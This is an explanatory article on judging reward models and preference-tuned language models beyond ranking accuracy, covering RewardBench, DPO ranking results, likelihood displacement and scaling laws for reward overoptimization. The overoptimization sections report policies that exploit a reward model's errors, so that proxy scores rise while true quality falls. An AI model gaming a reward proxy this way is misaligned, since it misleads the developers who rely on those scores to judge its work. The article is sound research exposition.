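# Measures beyond ranking accuracy for judging how well AI systems learn human preferences

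## What is ranking accuracy, and what does it leave out?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which people pick the option they like best from two or more, and a system learns to predict their picks. Developers of large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They usually train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to be higher for answers that people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, so its behavior depends heavily on how closely the scores match what people want.

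Researchers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Each pair counts as right or wrong, and nothing else about it affects the result.

### From comparisons to scores

Ranking accuracy is calculated from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer that a rater preferred. The literature calls the two answers "chosen" and "rejected". Raters compare answers mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a typical set-up, a rater chats with a model, receives two answers to the latest message and picks one. Some interfaces allow a tie. Others ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a five-point scale with a tie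 in the middle or, in early work at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), on an eight-point scale without one. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced those grades to a binary signal before training the reward model, so the strength of a preference can be lost before anyone computes accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) also describes a batch format in which raters rank four or more answers at once, with a ranking of four answers yielding six pairs.

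Lambert points out that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't have to come from a person. In mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and many teams use AI systems as raters. Companies have not disclosed how much of the data behind the latest commercial models comes from people.

To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend on the difference between two scores:

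$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

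$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the scores much more for a pair the model has badly wrong than for one it already has right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

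The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model needs testing on its accuracy on pairs held out of training, its calibration (whether answers it predicts will win 70% of the time do win about 70% of the time) and the behavior that results from using it. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, lists some of the ways real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry assumption: they drift, they depend on context and framing, and on complex questions they can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce such a circle.

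### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy $\pi$, writes answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected score $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

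Best-of-N uses the same scores without any training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the top of the ranking affects what the user receives.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy defines an implicit reward, which equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ up to a term that is the same for both answers, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was. A related measure for language models, policy ranking accuracy, uses the policy's probabilities alone and is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more likely than the other.

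Win rate measures how often a judge, human or machine, prefers the finished policy's answers to a baseline model's on the same prompts. It tests a reward model only indirectly, since the training algorithm and the prompts also affect the result. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution that win rates shift with the length of answers, the order in which the judge reads them and the choice of judge.

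### The formula and why it became standard

For a test set of $M$ preference pairs, ranking accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores get 50%.

Ranking accuracy is attractive because it can be computed from available preference labels, without true scores. Ideally, one would compare the reward model with the ground-truth reward, the score that expresses what people really prefer, but Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that this function is generally inaccessible. One could instead train a policy on the reward model and test the policy. That takes far more compute, and Wen and colleagues add that a poor result could come from either the reward model or the training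 run. Whether accuracy predicts how the policy turns out is a separate, empirical question. Accuracy also requires only that a system order two answers, so a model that returns scores, a DPO policy and a chatbot asked to pick the better answer can all go on one leaderboard.

RewardBench set the standard way to measure ranking accuracy when it appeared in 2024. Until then, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of existing preference datasets, where, according to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among raters capped accuracy at 60 to 70%. For RewardBench, Lambert's team assembled 2,985 new or reworked trios of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in code or a wrong fact. A model's score on each section is the percentage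 of trios in which it rates the chosen answer above the rejected one. The overall score also includes the older datasets as a fifth section, at half weight. Of more than 80 models, the best scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on hard chat.

In much of RewardBench, the "preferred" answer is the one the benchmark's builders could verify as better, which may not be the one a sample of people would pick. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a reward model can detect errors than that it can judge matters of taste.

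*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still mainly measures ranking accuracy, but it is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its prompts come with four answers instead of two, one correct and three incorrect, and a model gets credit only for scoring the correct one highest. This lowers the random baseline from 50% to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. A small part of the benchmark, 102 of its 1,865 prompts, goes beyond accuracy. These prompts have several equally valid answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and a model must also keep the score gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the right ones.

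Accuracy was still the usual measure in 2026. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the formula above and describes it as the criterion of earlier work. Yang and colleagues list accuracy on pairs, longer lists and best-of-N choices as the measures of preference agreement for both reward models and language-model judges. These judges are general-purpose models that read the answers and name the better one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2 by showing them the four answers in shuffled order. It leaves out the 102 prompts with several valid answers because they do not fit that format, but those prompts are the only part of the benchmark that measures gaps between scores.

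For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 preference pairs on legal tasks. They showed each pair to the AI judges twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results because judges tend to favor an answer for its position. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.85% accuracy and GPT-5.5 reached 83.66%, while the best purpose-built scoring model reached 78.14%. When the team re-checked 5% of the pairs blind, people agreed with one another around 80% of the time. The top judge matched the recorded labels more often than people matched each other, though the human figure is based on fewer than 70 pairs.

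The way ties are handled can change the results, even with this simple formula. Raters sometimes declare a tie, and *DualEval* (2026) discards such pairs before testing two reward models against human votes. Models also produce ties, and *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, finds that published benchmarks usually leave those pairs out. One model in its test, VisionReward, tied on 21% of pairs. It ranked second when those pairs were left out and seventh when they were counted as errors.

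### Two models with the same accuracy

A small example shows what the percentage omits. Suppose a prompt has four answers, A to D, whose true quality is known. Model X ranks them correctly except that it swaps the top two, while Model Y swaps only the bottom two.

| Answer | True quality | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 |

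The four answers make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. X gets only AB wrong and Y gets only CD wrong, so both have a ranking accuracy of 5 out of 6, or 83%.

When each model chooses among all four answers, as in best-of-4, X picks B, which has a quality of 8, and Y picks A, which has a quality of 9. Y does as well here as a perfect reward model would.

With fewer candidates, the comparison can reverse. If the language model supplies only two of the four answers, drawn at random, the average quality of the answer kept is as follows.

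| Candidates | Perfect model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.00 | 7.83 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 |

With two candidates, one draw in six consists of C and D, and Y then picks the answer of quality 1 over the one of quality 5. X's mistake lowers the quality by only one point when it occurs. With three or four candidates, at least one of A and B is always present, so Y's mistake never affects which answer the user gets. Which model is better therefore depends on how it is used, and this can't be determined from the 83% accuracy they share.

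### What the percentage discards

X and Y differ partly in the size of the preference each gets wrong. A and B differ by 1 point of quality and C and D by 4, but misordering either pair lowers accuracy by the same one-sixth. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap when a model orders a pair correctly. A third model that scores the four answers 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 orders all six pairs correctly and earns 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, its scores give A only a 57% chance of beating D, even though A is the best answer and D is very poor. The training loss would penalize those narrow gaps. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it contains less information than the loss used to train the model.

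A mistake's position in the ranking matters separately from its size. Best-of-4 uses only the top position, so X's small error at the top does harm, while Y's large error at the bottom does none. Some benchmarks now report a stricter figure for this reason. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each make one of four stylistically different answers the right one. It reports both accuracy over pairs and best-of-N accuracy, which gives credit only if the right answer outscores all three others. Across 24 reward models, the highest figures were 69.97% for pairs and 49.27% for best-of-N. In the four-answer example, this stricter measure would pass Y and fail X. But it would fail X equally if X had picked D, so it accounts for the mistake's position but not for how much quality was lost.

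Disagreement among raters is lost earlier, when each pair receives a single label. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer the first of two poems, and 99 of the same 100 prefer a working cake recipe to one that omits the flour. The rater share, written α, is 0.51 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second. If the label records the majority choice, both pairs enter the test set in the same form, and a model is penalized as much for choosing the second poem as for choosing the recipe without flour. If the label comes from one rater picked at random, no model can expect to match it more than 51% of the time on the poems. Disagreement thus produces the ceilings that Lambert and colleagues found in older test sets. Choosing pairs with a verifiable winner raises the ceiling but removes contested questions from the test.

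A label also doesn't record why the rater preferred one response. For example, a rater might compare two solutions to an algebra problem, a long correct one and a short one with a sign error, and prefer the long one because it is correct. A reward model that detects the error will rank this pair correctly, but so will one that adds points for length. Only a different pair could distinguish the two models, such as one in which the longer solution contains the error.

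Finally, accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, most of which some other model wrote. One of the easy chat subsets of RewardBench pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker system. Malik and colleagues used answers from 20 models, and Huang and colleagues from roughly 30. A policy in training writes its own answers, and they change as training proceeds. Suppose a strong policy produces only answers like A and B. X orders every such pair wrongly, so its accuracy on that policy's answers is zero, while Y's is 100%. For a weak policy that produces only answers like C and D, the figures reverse. Lambert reports that developers try to collect training pairs from the current family of models for a related reason: different models write in different patterns. A public benchmark uses the same answers for everyone, so it cannot be matched to each policy in this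 way.

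## Do models trained on preferences rank answers as people do?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether openly available language models tuned on preference pairs give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, as one would expect after such training. On most datasets, the models did so less than 60% of the time.

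### Policy ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured policy ranking accuracy, which can disagree with the accuracy of the same policy's implicit reward. Suppose the rejected answer was 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one before training and is 10 times as likely afterwards. Training has raised the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by a factor of 100, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the rejected answer is still more likely, so policy ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong. Chen and colleagues consider the policy's ranking more important in practice, because users receive answers sampled from the policy.

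The distinction matters when comparing published figures. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports 66.5% accuracy for ordinary DPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers, as measured by the implicit reward. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the two orderings agreed on only about half of pairs after DPO.

Ranking accuracy is affected by answer length because the probability a model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten tokens at 0.5 each give about 0.001, while twenty tokens at 0.6 each give about 0.00004. The longer answer is far less likely overall, even though its tokens have higher probabilities. Since raters tend to prefer longer answers, this lowers accuracy. Length normalization corrects for this by using the geometric mean per token,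 which is 0.5 for the shorter answer and 0.6 for the longer one, so the longer answer ranks higher. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody had a clear way to sample answers from normalized probabilities, so a correct order after normalization may have no effect on what the model writes. They therefore report accuracy both with and without normalization.

### How the tuned models did

The team tested four preference-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 DPO, Zephyr DPO and Gemma IT. They drew 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. On the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, the four models scored between 50.9% and 52.5% with length normalization and about 46% without it.

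The exception was one synthetic dataset, on which three of the four models scored above 94% after normalization. But those models had scored almost as high before preference tuning. Tuning made little difference on the other datasets either. On AlpacaFarm, a set of answer pairs with several human votes each, Zephyr's normalized accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after, and Tulu 2's went from 53.2% to 53.4%.

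The very low scores on another dataset, UltraFeedback, need to be interpreted differently because each prompt has four answers and Chen and colleagues gave credit only for reproducing the whole ranking. Guessing would succeed about 4% of the time, and the models scored between 1% and 4%.

### What perfect training would achieve

Accuracy near 50% would be less surprising if the training objective did not require higher accuracy. Both RLHF and DPO train the policy to fit the preferences while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the model before preference training. If the reference model strongly favors the worse of two answers, even perfect training might leave that answer ranked higher.

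Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues makes this exact. Write $y_w$ for the answer that most raters prefer, $y_l$ for the other, and α for the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO predicts that $y_w$ wins with probability

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

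Perfect training makes this prediction equal α. Solving for the policy's odds gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The same formula holds for perfectly optimized RLHF. Training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on how many raters agree and on β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model.

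If 70% of raters prefer the better answer (α = 0.7) and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer over the worse one by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. If the reference model favored the worse answer by about 22,000 to 1, the trained policy is still 4.6 times as likely to give the worse answer. More than 73% of raters would have to agree for the order to change. The policy has learned the preference exactly, since its implicit reward predicts that 70% of people will choose the better answer, but policy ranking accuracy counts it as a failure.

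The gain in log units varies enormously with both quantities:

| Rater share α | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 41 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 85 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 220 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 460 | 46 | 4.6 |

If every rater agrees, α is 1 and the formula gives infinite odds, so the objective has no finite optimum. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to release datasets with several ratings per pair.

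They used the formula to calculate idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a perfectly trained policy would order correctly. The calculation requires the share of raters who preferred each answer. Most datasets don't include this, so they used AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. For unanimous votes, they set the minority share to 0.001. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result.

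| Model | Observed, normalized | Median ideal, normalized | Observed, not normalized | Median ideal, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues call the distance between observed and idealized accuracy the alignment gap. It runs from 19 to 59 percentage points.

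The size of that gap is less certain than it looks in the table. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds, so idealized accuracy without normalization should stay near the reference models' accuracy of about 40%, unless most of their errors were tiny. But the lowest values the team reports across the five settings range from 67% to 91%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 0.1 or below, a common range for DPO, a three-to-one vote adds at least 11 log units, so high idealized accuracy is easier to believe. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of what people in general prefer.

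### Why the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Real training stops well short of the optimum. Theorem 4.1 gives the loss that DPO must reach on a pair before the policy orders it correctly. Let $c$ be the number of log units by which the reference model favors the rejected answer. The policy has the right order if and only if

$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 10, the loss must fall to 0.31 before the order flips. The perfectly trained policy in the earlier example has a loss of 0.36 on its pair, just above that threshold. With a gap of 50, the loss must fall to 0.007.

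Suppose training closes 30 of those 50 units. The loss falls 93%, to 0.05, but the rejected answer is still almost 500 million times as likely as the preferred one. The pair also now has little influence on training, because DPO weights each pair by how far its implicit reward is from the label, and this pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. Yuan and colleagues use the term "premature satisfaction" for the way the update shrinks once the policy has improved on the reference model, even if it still ranks the rejected answer higher.

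Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But at the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Pairs with a large reference gap tended to have longer answers, and the easy pairs usually had a clear winner.

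These experiments used only one training dataset, as the team acknowledges, and the theorems apply only to pairs in the training set. Yuan and colleagues provide a later check with a different model and dataset. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B had a policy ranking accuracy of 55.9% on evaluation pairs. Using a better reference model has limited benefit, since even one already trained with SimPO, which optimizes the policy's probabilities without a reference model, ranked the rejected answer higher on about 45% of pairs.

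Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever that model favors the rejected answer, so the training signal stays strong until the policy ranks the pair correctly. Accuracy rose from DPO's 55.9% to 60.4%, and HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons (the repeated figure is a coincidence). About four pairs in ten were still in the wrong order, so the fading signal is probably not the only cause. HyPO also assumes that the labels are right. When a label is wrong and the reference model favors the better answer, HyPO trains the policy towards the wrong order more strongly than DPO does.

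Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *FocalPO*, reducing the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly to concentrate on those it already ranks correctly. Llama-3-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 47.5% with DPO to 49.8% with FocalPO, while giving extra weight to misranked pairs did worse than DPO. The two results are compatible because FocalPO defines "misranked" by the implicit reward, whereas HyPO acts on the reference model's probabilities. But FocalPO's gain suggests that a policy can improve without correcting its hardest ranking errors.

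A model can also learn the wrong order if its training data compares some pairs of answers much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. The training data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third answers, but only 5 for each pair involving the second. DPO gave the three answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, making the best one the least likely. With 10 comparisons per pair, the best answer was the most likely, at 0.48. Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

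### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one's probability stays level or also falls. The lost probability goes to other answers the policy can write. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". When they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

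The cause is how the model represents words. It stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more likely as the model's internal state moves in the direction of that vector. Training on a pair shifts the state along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. In an invented example, "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 0). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −0.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

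For longer answers, Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers, and showed that high-scoring pairs contribute most to displacement. Displacement can make a model less safe. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented the drop.

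Later work also finds displacement outside such small examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on both training and test data. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred answers stopped growing late in DPO training, while that of rejected answers dropped sharply. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that when both answers lose probability, answers outside the training data gain it. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), answers that already had a high probability are the most likely to gain.

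DPO can raise or lower the probability of a preferred answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that DPO raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning comparisons exceeds the chance implied by the current model. An answer that wins 60% of comparisons will therefore become less probable if the model implies that it wins 80%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar result.

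Policy ranking accuracy does not measure displacement. In the example above, it would improve on the pair "No" and "Never" even as the model became more likely to answer "Yes".

### When ranking accuracy and win rate part

Chen and colleagues also asked whether models that rank answers better also write better ones. They saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one pass of DPO training and had each one answer 500 prompts from the training set. A GPT-4 annotator compared the answers with those of the reference model. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss was still declining at that stage, so the fall in win rate was not ordinary overfitting.

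In a second experiment, they trained nine versions of the model, multiplying the reference model's term in the loss by values from 0 to 2. The two measures rose and fell together when the multiplier was 1.25 or more, which again links their agreement to a strong influence from the reference model.

The team speculates that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Displacement could produce the same pattern, since the policy would increasingly generate answers that no rater had compared. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it relies on one small model and one automated judge.

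Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study training, not to score a model's quality. A model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poorly. They also suggest studying calibration measures, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) has since found that DPO made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's confidence less well calibrated.

Two members of the team, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later made a more general case for win rate in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two conditions for evaluating a policy from preference data. If the policy always writes the same answer and is compared with one fixed alternative, its score must increase with the probability that people prefer its answer. If it writes many answers, each must count in proportion to how often the policy produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets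 both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it gives a pair of answers the policy would almost never write as much weight as a pair it writes often.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that improving the DPO objective does not necessarily improve win rate, and they recommend using win rate to choose among the checkpoints of a DPO run. The developer still has to choose the baseline and the judge, and a biased judge could lead them to pick the wrong checkpoint.

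## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

A reward model with higher ranking accuracy tends to produce a better language model, but reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce language models of quite different quality. One reason is that optimization favors the answers with the highest scores, including those that score highly only because of the reward model's errors. The fixed set of pairs used to measure accuracy may contain few such answers.

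### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimized for a reward model's scores before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the ground-truth reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy.

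The ground-truth reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. This is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues tracked it against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. Writing $d$ for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gain in ground-truth reward follows

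$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this α is not the rater share). The constant α sets how fast the reward rises early on, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gain.

For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.99 at N = 16, peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and checked it against a run up to 60,000.

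Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher ground-truth reward. The team also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this. If this were true, developers could judge a proxy mostly by its held-out loss.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

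$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best of many random answers grows very slowly with their number. In the experiment, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely as M went from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log M, since moving the policy further risks overoptimization. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and no human preferences were involved.

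Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as a proxy for ground-truth reward. The late fall in win rate in the Pythia DPO run may well be due to overoptimization.

### Ten reward models, each in turn as the truth

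Wen and colleagues directly tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on a mix of public preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs.

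They optimized a policy against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-N with N = 1,280. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To estimate regret, the ground-truth reward lost by optimizing the proxy, they used the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

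$J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimized against the proxy and against the ground truth. If the starting policy earns 2 points, the policy optimized against the proxy earns 5 and the one optimized against the ground truth earns 6, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, because it is the share of the possible gain that the proxy-optimized policy achieved. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse.

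Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench and compared it with this ratio using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The PPO figure is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives 0.48 for the same reward models, also without a penalty.

A developer usually wants to know whether the most accurate reward model will give the best policy. Wen and colleagues took the rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model and averaged 1/rank over the ground truths. This average would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

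A modest penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the Spearman correlation for PPO to 0.67, possibly because the policy's answers then stay closer to those in the test. The penalty also lowered the average of 1/rank to 0.40, so accuracy predicted the overall order better but the winner less well.

The 90 combinations provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would, because all ten reward models share a base model and most of their training labels. Real reward models also differ in ways other than label noise. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy predicted the best-of-N outcome much less well than when they varied the size and type of the base model. They also tried publicly available reward models with best-of-32 and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. More accurate models generally got higher grades, but grades again varied widely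 among models of similar accuracy.

### Which test pairs predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of four different models and found that accuracy was not consistently more predictive when the answers came from the language model being optimized. With that model's answers, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mix.

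The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by ground-truth reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which moves the policy toward high-reward answers, where the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Many benchmark pairs set a good answer against a clearly flawed one, so they barely test that ability.

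The choice of prompts used to measure accuracy also matters. In best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. A developer using best-of-N to improve mathematics should therefore look at the mathematics score rather than the average. In PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics correlated with the mathematics outcome at only 0.15, less than accuracy on safety prompts did. PPO trains one policy on all prompts together, so training on one category can affect answers in another.

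Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. For PPO, the correlation weakened steadily as the share of changed prompts grew, while rewording had less effect for best-of-N. They also found that measures using several answers per prompt predicted the outcome somewhat better than accuracy did.

### What accuracy would imply if errors were random

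Wen and colleagues work out what accuracy implies about overoptimization when the learned reward is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. They express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the integral also has a simple closed form, derived here from their equation.

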